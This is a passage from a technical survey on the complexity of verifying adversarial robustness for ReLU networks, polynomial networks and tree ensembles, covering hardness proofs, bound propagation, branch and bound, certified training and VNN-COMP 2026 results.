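The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, but Soltanalian proves that adding a little random noise does not guarantee that exact verification of ReLU networks is fast on average. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, does have this guarantee. It can take exponential time on specially built problems, but it is fast on average after small random changes to the numbers.

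The proof uses formulas in which every clause has exactly three literals. Each clause becomes four hidden units. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the values of its literals, the clause contributes

⅔ [ ReLU(ℓ₁ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₂ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₃ − ½) ] − ReLU( (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − ⅓ )

The last unit cancels the extra reward when more than one literal is true.

| True literals | First three units | Fourth unit | Total |
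|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Setting every input to ½, which made the earlier translation fail, now gives −1/6 for each clause. More generally, Soltanalian proves that rounding all inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The network's maximum is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at the same time.

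To allow for noise, the proof needs a wide gap between the two possible answers. Even if it is known that either all of a formula's clauses can be satisfied at once or at most 90% can, it is NP-hard to tell which. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

Soltanalian then adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, all of which were originally between −1 and 1. There are at most 14m + 4 weights and biases, and the noise on each can shift the output by at most twice its own size. The sum of these worst-case shifts averages at most about 0.009m, which is smaller than the margin, and both grow in proportion to m. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8),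 which is negligible for large formulas.

Therefore, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every noisy network of this kind unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

The amount of noise the proof can tolerate depends on the size of the gap. Soltanalian built networks from 1 to 128 copies of a small block of clauses and measured the noise level at which the proof's guarantee failed half the time. When every block contained an unavoidable false clause, this level stayed at about 0.0011. When only one block did, it fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as the network grew, because the total noise increased while the margin stayed the same.

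In Soltanalian's theorem, the noise changes the weights once, and verification then uses their exact values. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers a harder problem, in which an attacker can choose the weights, within given intervals, as well as the input. The unknown weights multiply unknown values inside the network, so the constraints are no longer linear. Deciding whether the attacker can succeed becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even if every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, a case that takes polynomial time when the weights are known.

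### Few inputs, many layers

Many of these constructions need many inputs, so the problem might be easier for networks with few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that lists the activation regions one layer at a time. It starts with the whole space, cuts each region where the next layer's units switch, and discards the pieces with no volume. It then solves a linear programme in each remaining region. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, the running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the network.

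This is polynomial for any fixed d and h, but the exponent grows with both, much as it grows with k for k-NN. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units, n^(hd) is a million for two inputs and 10³⁰ for ten. Froese and colleagues prove that, even with one hidden layer, the exponent must grow in proportion to d if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is the widely used assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

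Their proof also uses cliques, but it needs far fewer dimensions than the k-NN construction. Each vertex of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to find a clique with one vertex of each colour. The network has one input for each colour. Every vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21. Groups of three ReLUs form narrow spikes of height 1. One set of spikes adds 1 to the output when an input equals the number of a vertex of its colour, and another adds 1 when two inputs have the same sum as a pair of connected vertices. With three colours, the output can reach 6 if the graph has a triangle with one vertex of each colour. Otherwise it never exceeds 5. A single input can represent any vertex of its colour, so adding vertices requires more hidden units but no more inputs.

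If the number of layers can grow, even one input is enough for NP-hardness. Two units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half by computing

2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Twenty such layers in a row have only 40 units but divide the interval into 2²⁰, or about a million, linear pieces. A single hidden layer of 40 units could divide it into at most 41.

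*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer. The paper also considers systems that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as its input, as can happen when a network controls a machine. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether such a system will reach a given set of states.

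### Polynomial activations

If a network's hidden units compute a polynomial, such as z², its decision boundary is a curved surface described by polynomial equations, with no linear pieces to list. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) compute the l2 radius in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* by finding all the critical points on this surface. These are the points where the line to the input meets the surface at a right angle, and the nearest point on a smooth boundary is always one of them.

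For example, suppose the output is z₁² + 4z₂² and the label changes when it reaches 4, so the boundary is an ellipse. The distance from an input at (1, 0) to the boundary has four critical points. The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are at distances 1 and 3, while (1.333, 0.745) and (1.333, −0.745) are both at distance 0.816, which is the smallest and therefore the radius.

To find the critical points, Alexandr and colleagues start from a system of equations with known solutions and gradually change it into the one they need, following each solution as it moves. They have to include complex solutions, which they discard at the end. The total number of solutions for a typical input, which is 4 for the ellipse, is called the Euclidean distance degree, and they use it to measure how hard a network is to analyse.

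This number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The standard upper limit is the product of the degrees of the equations. For a cubic boundary and 784 inputs, that is 3⁷⁸⁵, or about 10³⁷⁴. The actual number can be lower. Alexandr and colleagues found that small networks with a simplified form of the attention mechanism used in transformers had fewer critical points than typical cubic surfaces in the same number of dimensions.

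Quadratic boundaries are an easier case. Marro and Lombardi cite a 2019 polynomial-time algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues for classifiers defined by a polynomial of degree 2. The algorithm either finds an attack or proves that the classifier is robust.

### Trained networks can be easier

None of these theorems shows that typical trained networks are hard to analyse. The proofs use networks designed to represent graphs or formulas, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. Marro and Lombardi note that proving a result about average difficulty would require assumptions about the training data and is still very difficult except in special cases. Soltanalian's theorem covers noisy versions of the worst-case networks, but leaves open whether training creates margins that make verification fast.

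A small permitted change can also leave most hidden units fixed as active or inactive for every allowed input. If only 20 of a network's 300 units can switch, there are at most about a million patterns to check instead of about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues saw a similar effect on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, where at any one time their solver had to consider both states for far fewer than 300 units.

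Attacks can also come close to the exact radius on trained networks. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on small networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and kept the best result for each image. On average, these results exceeded the exact radius by 2.04% to 4.65%. The comparison was possible only because the networks were small enough for an exact solver.

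## What neural-network verifiers can compute

A neural-network verifier takes a network, an input and a size ε, and tries to determine whether any change to the input of size up to ε alters the prediction. It first computes a range for each hidden unit that contains every value the unit can receive under such changes. A unit whose range lies above zero is always active, and one whose range lies below zero is always inactive, so both behave linearly. Units whose ranges extend to both sides of zero make the problem difficult because the ranges don't settle whether they are active or inactive.

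### One ReLU as a switch

Take an undecided unit that receives a value z between −1 and 2 and outputs y = max(0, z). A switch variable a, which must be 0 or 1, lets us describe this unit exactly with four linear inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2a, y ≤ z + 1 − a

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities give y = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth give y = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. For a general range from l to u, the last two inequalities become y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

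The weighted sums between layers are already linear, so these inequalities turn the whole network into a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then look for the smallest change to the input that makes another label's score reach the current label's. If the solver finishes, the size of that change is the exact radius. MIPVerify, the program that Marro and Lombardi used to find exact radii, encodes networks this way.

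### The triangle relaxation

The programme becomes an ordinary linear one, solvable in polynomial time, if the switch may take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities then leaves

y ≤ ⅔(z + 1)

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this describes a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The ReLU follows the two lower sides. The triangle also includes outputs that the ReLU cannot produce, and the error is greatest at z = 0, where the unit outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value from 0 to ⅔.

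Every real output lies inside the triangle, so a proof that no point of the relaxed problem changes the label is a valid certificate. But a point that does change the label may not be an attack, because it may use outputs that the network cannot produce. The error also depends on the range of z. If the bounds on z were −10 and 20, the greatest error would be 6.67 instead of 0.67.

### Passing bounds through the layers

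Solving a large linear programme for every unit is slow, so most verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates bounds layer by layer with simple arithmetic. A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how it works:

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The classifier returns B when g is at least 1 and A otherwise. The input is the origin, and the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε. The largest value of g is 2ε, reached whenever x₁ = ε, so the l-infinity radius is 0.5.

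Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, keeps only a lowest and highest value for each unit. Both units receive values between −2ε and 2ε, so each outputs at most 2ε and the sum is at most 4ε. This certifies only changes smaller than 0.25. The method treats the two units as independent, although increasing x₂ raises one unit's input and lowers the other's.

CROWN, a more precise method, keeps bounds that are linear functions of the original input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how it replaces each undecided ReLU with a line above it and a line below it, then works backwards from the output. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, which here is ½(z + 2ε). Adding the two upper lines gives

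g ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2ε) + ½(x₁ − x₂ + 2ε) = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε

Because x₂ cancels, the certificate rises to 0.333. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid for the lower line, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to get the best bound.

The difference between intervals and linear bounds can grow quickly with depth. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the inner linear bounds of MNIST networks with intervals. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

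### Branch and bound

For ε = 0.45, the true maximum in the example is 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so the prediction is safe. The linear bound is 1.35, which is too high to prove this. Branch and bound resolves this by splitting the problem into two cases, one where an undecided unit is active and one where it is inactive. The unit is linear in each case, and the verifier computes new bounds.

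| First unit | Second unit | Upper bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Undecided | 0.9 | Safe |
| Active | Undecided | 1.35 | Split again |
| Active | Inactive | 0.9 | Safe |
| Active | Active | 0.9 | Safe |

The three safe branches cover every permitted change, so together they form a certificate. The verifier didn't need to split the first branch, which covers two of the four activation patterns.

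Each branch also adds a constraint on the input, which plain bound propagation cannot use. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains how β-CROWN uses it through multipliers, which work like the dual weights for 1-NN. Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on 3x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, in a branch where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0. Without the branch constraint, the bound is 4. Subtracting x₁ + x₂ cannot lower the expression in this branch, and the result, 2x₁, is at most 2, so the bound improves to 2.

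With N undecided units there can be 2^N final branches, so the search tree grows exponentially in the worst case, as expected from the hardness theorems. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that tightening the bounds after every split slows this growth. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) skip some intermediate steps by splitting several units at once.

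### From yes-or-no answers to the radius

A complete verifier can find the radius to any desired accuracy by repeatedly halving the range between a size proved safe and the size of a known attack. In the example, intervals certify that changes below 0.25 are safe, and the point (1, 0) is an attack of size 1. The verifier tests the midpoint, 0.625, and finds an attack. It then proves that 0.4375 is safe and finds an attack within 0.531. After ten tests, the range is less than 0.001 wide.

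Verification tends to take longest when ε is close to the radius. At ε = 0.3, the linear bound is 0.9 and no splitting is necessary, while at 0.45 the verifier needs three final branches. A larger ε also widens the ranges, so more units become undecided. When ε is well above the radius, an attack usually finds an adversarial example quickly. If time runs out for the values in between, the radius is known only to lie between the largest certified ε and the size of the smallest successful attack.

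### The limit on separate relaxations

For the example network, no convex relaxation that treats each unit separately can prove a better bound than 3ε, because the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains all of a unit's possible input-output pairs. In 2019, Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. They found that even the best relaxation of this kind left a large gap between certificates and attacks on trained networks.

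Later methods added constraints that involve several units at once. In the example, the two outputs together satisfy

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ + ε

The left-hand side is convex and the right-hand side is linear, so checking the four corners of the box is enough. The new bound is 2ε, which gives the exact radius of 0.5 without any splitting. However, a network has a huge number of groups of units, and a verifier has to choose which ones to consider. BICCOS, an extension of β-CROWN, derives such constraints from branches that the search has already ruled out.

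### What verifiers solved in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams took part in 2025, and the main track had 16 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 24 main benchmarks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These 24 benchmarks contained 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property to check and a time limit.

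The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU) with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), finding 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 46%.

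The table gives the winner's results on eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% of 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 s | 100% of 100 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 84.4% of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% of 200 |
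| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 88.5% of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 100% of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 61.5% of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 80% of 45 |

The overall figure of 94% depends on which problems the benchmarks include, so it is not the share of ordinary images that a verifier can handle. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark whose architecture has a single hidden layer of 128 units, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, by contrast, exclude images that basic CROWN could certify, so their percentages describe the harder cases.

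Verifiers can now fully solve problems for networks with a few hundred ReLUs and a handful of inputs. When researchers first analysed the collision-avoidance networks, some problems took days or never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem. On the 3-SAT benchmark, verifiers can also solve moderately large examples of an NP-hard problem, with up to 100 variables.

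For image classifiers with millions of parameters, a complete verifier often runs out of time before reaching an answer. α,β-CROWN found neither an attack nor a proof of robustness within 100 seconds on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 problems.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but its benchmark includes problems where as little as one pixel can change, and most units can then stay either active or inactive under every allowed change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this benchmark excludes most inputs with known attacks, so it is a weak test of whether the proofs are correct. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

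Verifiers still fail on some networks. The traffic-sign networks in the competition use binary values internally instead of ReLUs. No verifier proved any of them robust on any image, and all 36 of the winner's solutions were attacks. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, which is far smaller than a current large language model.

Even a successful proof depends on the software being correct. The organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding errors can also change the answer when an input lies extremely close to a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a longer-term goal, that verifiers output proofs that other programs can check. The dual weights already provide such a proof for 1-NN.

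### Splitting the work between processors

The branches of a search tree are separate problems, so a verifier can process many at the same time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that current software can compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of branches in a single pass on one GPU. Using several GPUs increases this number. In the worst case, however, each additional undecided unit doubles the number of branches, so 1,024 times as many processors can compensate for only ten more units.

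Parallel processing can make verification much faster. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness to l0 changes, in which the attacker may alter only a limited number of inputs, and shares the work between several GPUs. On convolutional networks, it was 11.5 times as fast as an earlier verifier when it used parallel processing, but only 1.1 times as fast when it did not.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead tried to reduce the memory each GPU needs by splitting a network's weights between two GPUs. When they ran CROWN alone on wide networks, this lowered peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. It didn't help with branch and bound, because the verifier stores a separate set of α-CROWN slopes for each branch. For a six-layer MNIST network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes.

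### How close attacks come to the exact radius

When a verifier cannot finish, the radius found by an attack may still be close to the true one. In Marro and Lombardi's comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best of seven attacks gave a radius only a few per cent above the exact one on average. They measured changes in the l-infinity norm on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, some trained normally and some trained to resist attacks. With the strongest attack settings, the overestimate was less than 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel in a standard image file, for about 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images.

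The errors were also predictable, as a linear function of the attack's distance explained about 99% of the variation in the true radius. Such a function can improve an estimate of the radius, but it cannot prove that no closer adversarial example exists.

These results leave out the images for which MIPVerify did not find the optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If attacks also do worse on those images, the true average error is larger. The networks were also weak classifiers, with at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The experiment used about 45,000 processor-core hours, or roughly one hour for each combination of image and network. A faster version of the attacks, with similar accuracy, took about eight hours on a desktop computer.

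### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Certified training computes bounds for each training image and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong label. The most successful methods use intervals, even though these are the least precise bounds. If every input to a layer can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, a unit with weights 3 and −4 can move by up to 0.7. Training therefore favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. A narrow range is less likely to include zero, so fewer units are left undecided.

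Penalising only the interval bounds restricts the network heavily, so newer methods combine these bounds with attacks. SABR runs an attack and computes intervals for a smaller box around the input it finds. MTL-IBP adds an interval-based penalty to an attack-based one, with adjustable weights.

The table gives Ladner and colleagues' results for networks trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered, and certified accuracy is the share that it provably classifies correctly under every permitted l-infinity change. They ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

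| Permitted change | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Clean accuracy is much lower than with ordinary training, which achieves well over 90% on CIFAR-10. The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the standard network is both correct and robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images, and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

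*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. With careful tuning, the original 2018 interval method was still among the best when clean accuracy had priority. The paper also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which makes published results look better than they should. Tuning on separate images gave worse combinations of clean and certified accuracy in every case.

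Verification accounted for much of the computing time. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks for changes of 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks performed best, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than spending more time on the images left unresolved.

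Another approach is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores small. If the winning label's lead over every other label can shrink by at most L per unit of change to the input, a lead of m certifies the label against all changes smaller than m/L. For l2 changes, each layer has a maximum factor by which it can stretch a distance, and the product of these factors limits how far the scores can move together per unit of change. The lead is a difference between two scores, so it can shrink up to √2 times as fast, and a valid L is √2 times the product. With three layers that can each at most double a distance, the product is 8 and L is about 11.3, so a lead of 2 certifies changes below about 0.177. Training the layers to stretch distances less improves the certificate but makes it harder for the network to separate similar images with different labels.

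### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's units by replacing the classifier. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, which must be above ½, no l2 change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

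can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certificate is 1.16. This works for a network of any size, because it only requires running the network. In practice p has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network's radius at the same input may be close to zero.

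## Decision trees and tree ensembles

Unlike neural networks, nearest-neighbour rules are non-parametric, which means they grow with the training data instead of having a fixed set of weights. Their output is also constant within each piece, so an attack has no gradient (slope) to follow. Decision trees and ensembles that add many trees together share these properties. The radius is even easier to compute for a single tree than for a 1-NN rule, but computing it for an ensemble is NP-hard, so these properties can't be what makes exact analysis possible.

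### One box for each leaf

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the inputs that reach a leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, which may extend to infinity. Suppose a tree first tests whether z₁ is at most 2. If it is, the tree tests whether z₂ is at most 3, and otherwise whether z₂ is at most 1.5. In both cases "yes" leads to the label A and "no" to B. The distances from an input at the origin to the four leaves' boxes are as follows.

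| Box | Label | Nearest point | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 2, z₂ ≤ 3 | A | – | – | – | – |
| z₁ ≤ 2, z₂ > 3 | B | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| z₁ > 2, z₂ ≤ 1.5 | A | – | – | – | – |
| z₁ > 2, z₂ > 1.5 | B | (2, 1.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The radius is 3 in l1, 2.5 in l2 and 2 in l-infinity. No optimiser is needed because each coordinate of the nearest point can be found separately. A coordinate already within the box's range stays the same, and any other moves to the nearer end of the range. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single pass through the tree gives the l-infinity radius in time proportional to the number of nodes.

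### Adding trees together

In an ensemble, each leaf holds a number. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the label depends on the sum of those leaves' numbers. This sum is constant across the region where the leaves' boxes all overlap.

Suppose the tree above scores 1 for A and −1 for B, and a second tree adds 2 if z₁ is at most 1 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The ensemble returns A if the total is positive. The two trees have eight combinations of leaves, but two of these are empty because z₁ cannot be both above 2 and at most 1. The point (0, 3) now gets a total of 1 and therefore the label A, so the l1 radius rises from 3 to 3.5.

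The upper limit given earlier, L to the power T for T trees with L leaves each, is about 10¹⁵⁰ for 100 trees with 32 leaves each. The number of features also limits how many combinations of leaves can occur. With only two features, the 3,100 thresholds in these 100 trees form a grid of at most 2.4 million cells. Chen and colleagues prove that exact analysis takes polynomial time for any fixed number of features, although the exponent grows with that number.

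### A logical formula made of small trees

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove NP-hardness by translating 3-SAT into an ensemble. A coordinate above 0.5 means "true", and any other value means "false". Each clause becomes a tree with three tests, one for each of its variables, and four leaves. In a formula with m clauses, the one leaf reached when the clause is false has the value −m, and the other three have the value 1.

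If an input satisfies every clause, the total is m. If any clause is false, the total is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. The ensemble therefore gives a positive output for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Inputs between 0 and 1, which undermined the first proof for ReLU networks, do not affect this one because the trees only test whether a coordinate is above 0.5.

The proof holds however the attacker's change is measured, because deciding whether any input at all gets the other label is already hard. As with ReLU networks, this also means that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius to within any finite factor, unless P = NP.

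Every tree in this construction is trivial to analyse alone, but their sum is hard to analyse because the attacker needs one input that reaches a suitable leaf in every tree. A ReLU network with one hidden layer also sums simple functions, and the cut-size network described earlier is hard to analyse for the same reason.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, examine how the size and number of trees affect the difficulty of finding how few features must change to alter a prediction. This takes polynomial time for one tree but is NP-complete for ensembles, even if every tree is small. It also takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, but is W[1]-hard when the number of trees is the parameter, as it is for k-NN when k is the parameter. Bassan and colleagues credit some of these results to Ordyniak and colleagues (2024).

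A few large trees are therefore easier to analyse than many small ones. Two 1,000-leaf trees have at most a million combinations of leaves, while 200 ten-leaf trees have the same total number of leaves but up to 10²⁰⁰ combinations.

### Boosted trees with one split

Decision stumps, which are trees with a single test, are an important exception. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) studies boosted stumps, which a training algorithm adds one at a time to improve the ensemble. It gives an exact method for deciding whether any l-infinity change of a given size alters the prediction, in time of order T log T for T stumps.

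Each stump depends on one feature, so the total splits into a separate sum for each feature. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can choose the worst permitted value of each feature separately. Sorting the thresholds takes most of the computing time.

For example, the numbers from the earlier knapsack problem give an ensemble of three stumps. The total starts at 6 and falls by 3 when z₁ reaches 2, by 4 when z₂ reaches 3, and by 5 when z₃ reaches 4. The label changes when the total is no longer positive. From the origin, an l-infinity change of 3 can cross the first two thresholds, which lowers the total to −1. A smaller change can cross only the first, so the radius is 3.

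These three stumps divide the space into eight boxes. With 784 stumps on different features, there would be about 10²³⁶ boxes, but the calculation would still be quick. Exact analysis is possible when there are few convex pieces, but it can also be possible when there are many, if the problem can be split up in another way.

The shortcut fails for l1 changes because the limit applies to the sum of the changes across all features. In the example, the smallest l1 change that lowers the total by at least 6 crosses the first two thresholds, for a total change of 2 + 3 = 5. Finding the smallest such change in general is the knapsack problem again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, prove that exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for l1 and l2. If the only limit is on how many features the attacker may change (an l0 limit),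 the problem is easy again, because the attacker's best choice is the features that can lower the total most.

| Classifier | l-infinity changes | l0 changes | l1 or l2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Ensemble of stumps | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Restricting ensembles of deeper trees doesn't remove the difficulty for l1 and l2 either. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) considers "large-spread" ensembles, whose structure makes an attack's effects on different trees easier to combine. Verification then becomes a knapsack problem, which is quick to solve when the numbers involved are small but NP-hard in general.

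For stumps and l-infinity changes, the exact calculation is fast enough to use during training. Andriushchenko and Hein trained stumps to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. Ordinary stumps misclassified 1.7% of unchanged test images, but permitted changes could raise their error to 99.9%. Training on the exact worst case reduced this robust error to 9.2% and raised the error on unchanged images to 3.0%.

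### An exact attack by integer programming

For deeper trees, Kantchelian and colleagues compute the radius with a mixed-integer programme. In the four-leaf tree above, let p, q and r be switches that equal 1 when z₁ ≤ 2, z₂ ≤ 3 and z₂ ≤ 1.5 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The constraint r ≤ q rules out impossible combinations, because any number that is at most 1.5 is also at most 3. The l1 distance from the origin to the nearest point with given switches is

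2(1 − p) + 1.5(1 − q) + 1.5(1 − r)

The first box labelled B has p = 1 and q = r = 0, which gives a distance of 3. The nearest part of the other B box has p = r = 0 and q = 1, which gives 3.5. The squared l2 distance is also linear in the switches, with coefficients 4, 6.75 and 2.25, so the programme doesn't need a quadratic objective.

In an ensemble, each leaf also has a variable that equals 1 if the altered input reaches it. Linear constraints select one leaf in each tree, match those leaves to the switches and require the sum of their values to change sign. The programme's size is proportional to the ensemble's, but solving it can take exponential time.

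Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact radii this way for 100 MNIST images of 2s and 6s, using an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 (at most four tests between the root and a leaf). Of the seven types of model they compared, boosted trees and random forests were the least robust in every norm tested. However, the figures for the neural network and one other model came from attacks, so the true differences may have been smaller.

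They then trained a second ensemble of 1,000 trees, with depth 6, on more than 11 million adversarial examples. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core processor. The best attacks it found in an hour changed more pixels than those on the original ensemble, but they were smaller than the original ensemble's radii in l1, l2 and l-infinity. This is good evidence that robustness fell in those three norms. The improvement in the number of pixels is less certain because the solver might have missed an attack that changes fewer.

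### Certificates from compatible leaves

A quick way to certify robustness is to take the worst reachable leaf of each tree and add up their values. Like interval bounds for networks, this method doesn't check that a single altered input could produce all these values.

Suppose an ensemble of two trees keeps its label as long as their total is positive, and the input is at 0 on a line and can move by up to 2. One tree outputs −1 for inputs above 1 and 2 for all others. The other outputs −1 for inputs below −1 and 2 for all others. Adding each tree's worst leaf gives −2, so a certificate based on that sum fails. But no input is both above 1 and below −1, so the total is always at least 1 and the prediction is safe.

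Chen and colleagues account for these conflicts with a graph. Each leaf that the attacker can reach is a vertex, and an edge connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique with one leaf from each tree is then a combination that some permitted input can produce. Checking pairs is enough because boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common point. Three discs, by contrast, can overlap in pairs and leave a gap in the middle.

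Finding the worst clique across all the trees is the original hard problem. Chen and colleagues instead merge small groups of trees, usually two to four at a time, and list the cliques within each group. Adding up the worst total from each group gives a certificate. Merging the groups again improves it, and merging all the trees into one group gives the exact answer.

In 2019 they compared this certificate with the exact l-infinity radius and with an attack that needs no gradients. The table shows average results for four boosted ensembles, with all features scaled between 0 and 1.

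| Dataset | Certificate | Exact radius | Attack | Time for certificate | Time for exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 0.6 s | 23 s |
| Web spam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.4 s | 47 s |
| Particle collisions | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 1.3 s | 68 min |

The certificates reached between 66% and 99% of the exact radius. The attack was much less reliable, and its average radius on web spam was about 35 times the true average. For particle collisions, the exact average covers only 50 inputs instead of 500 because each one took so long to compute.

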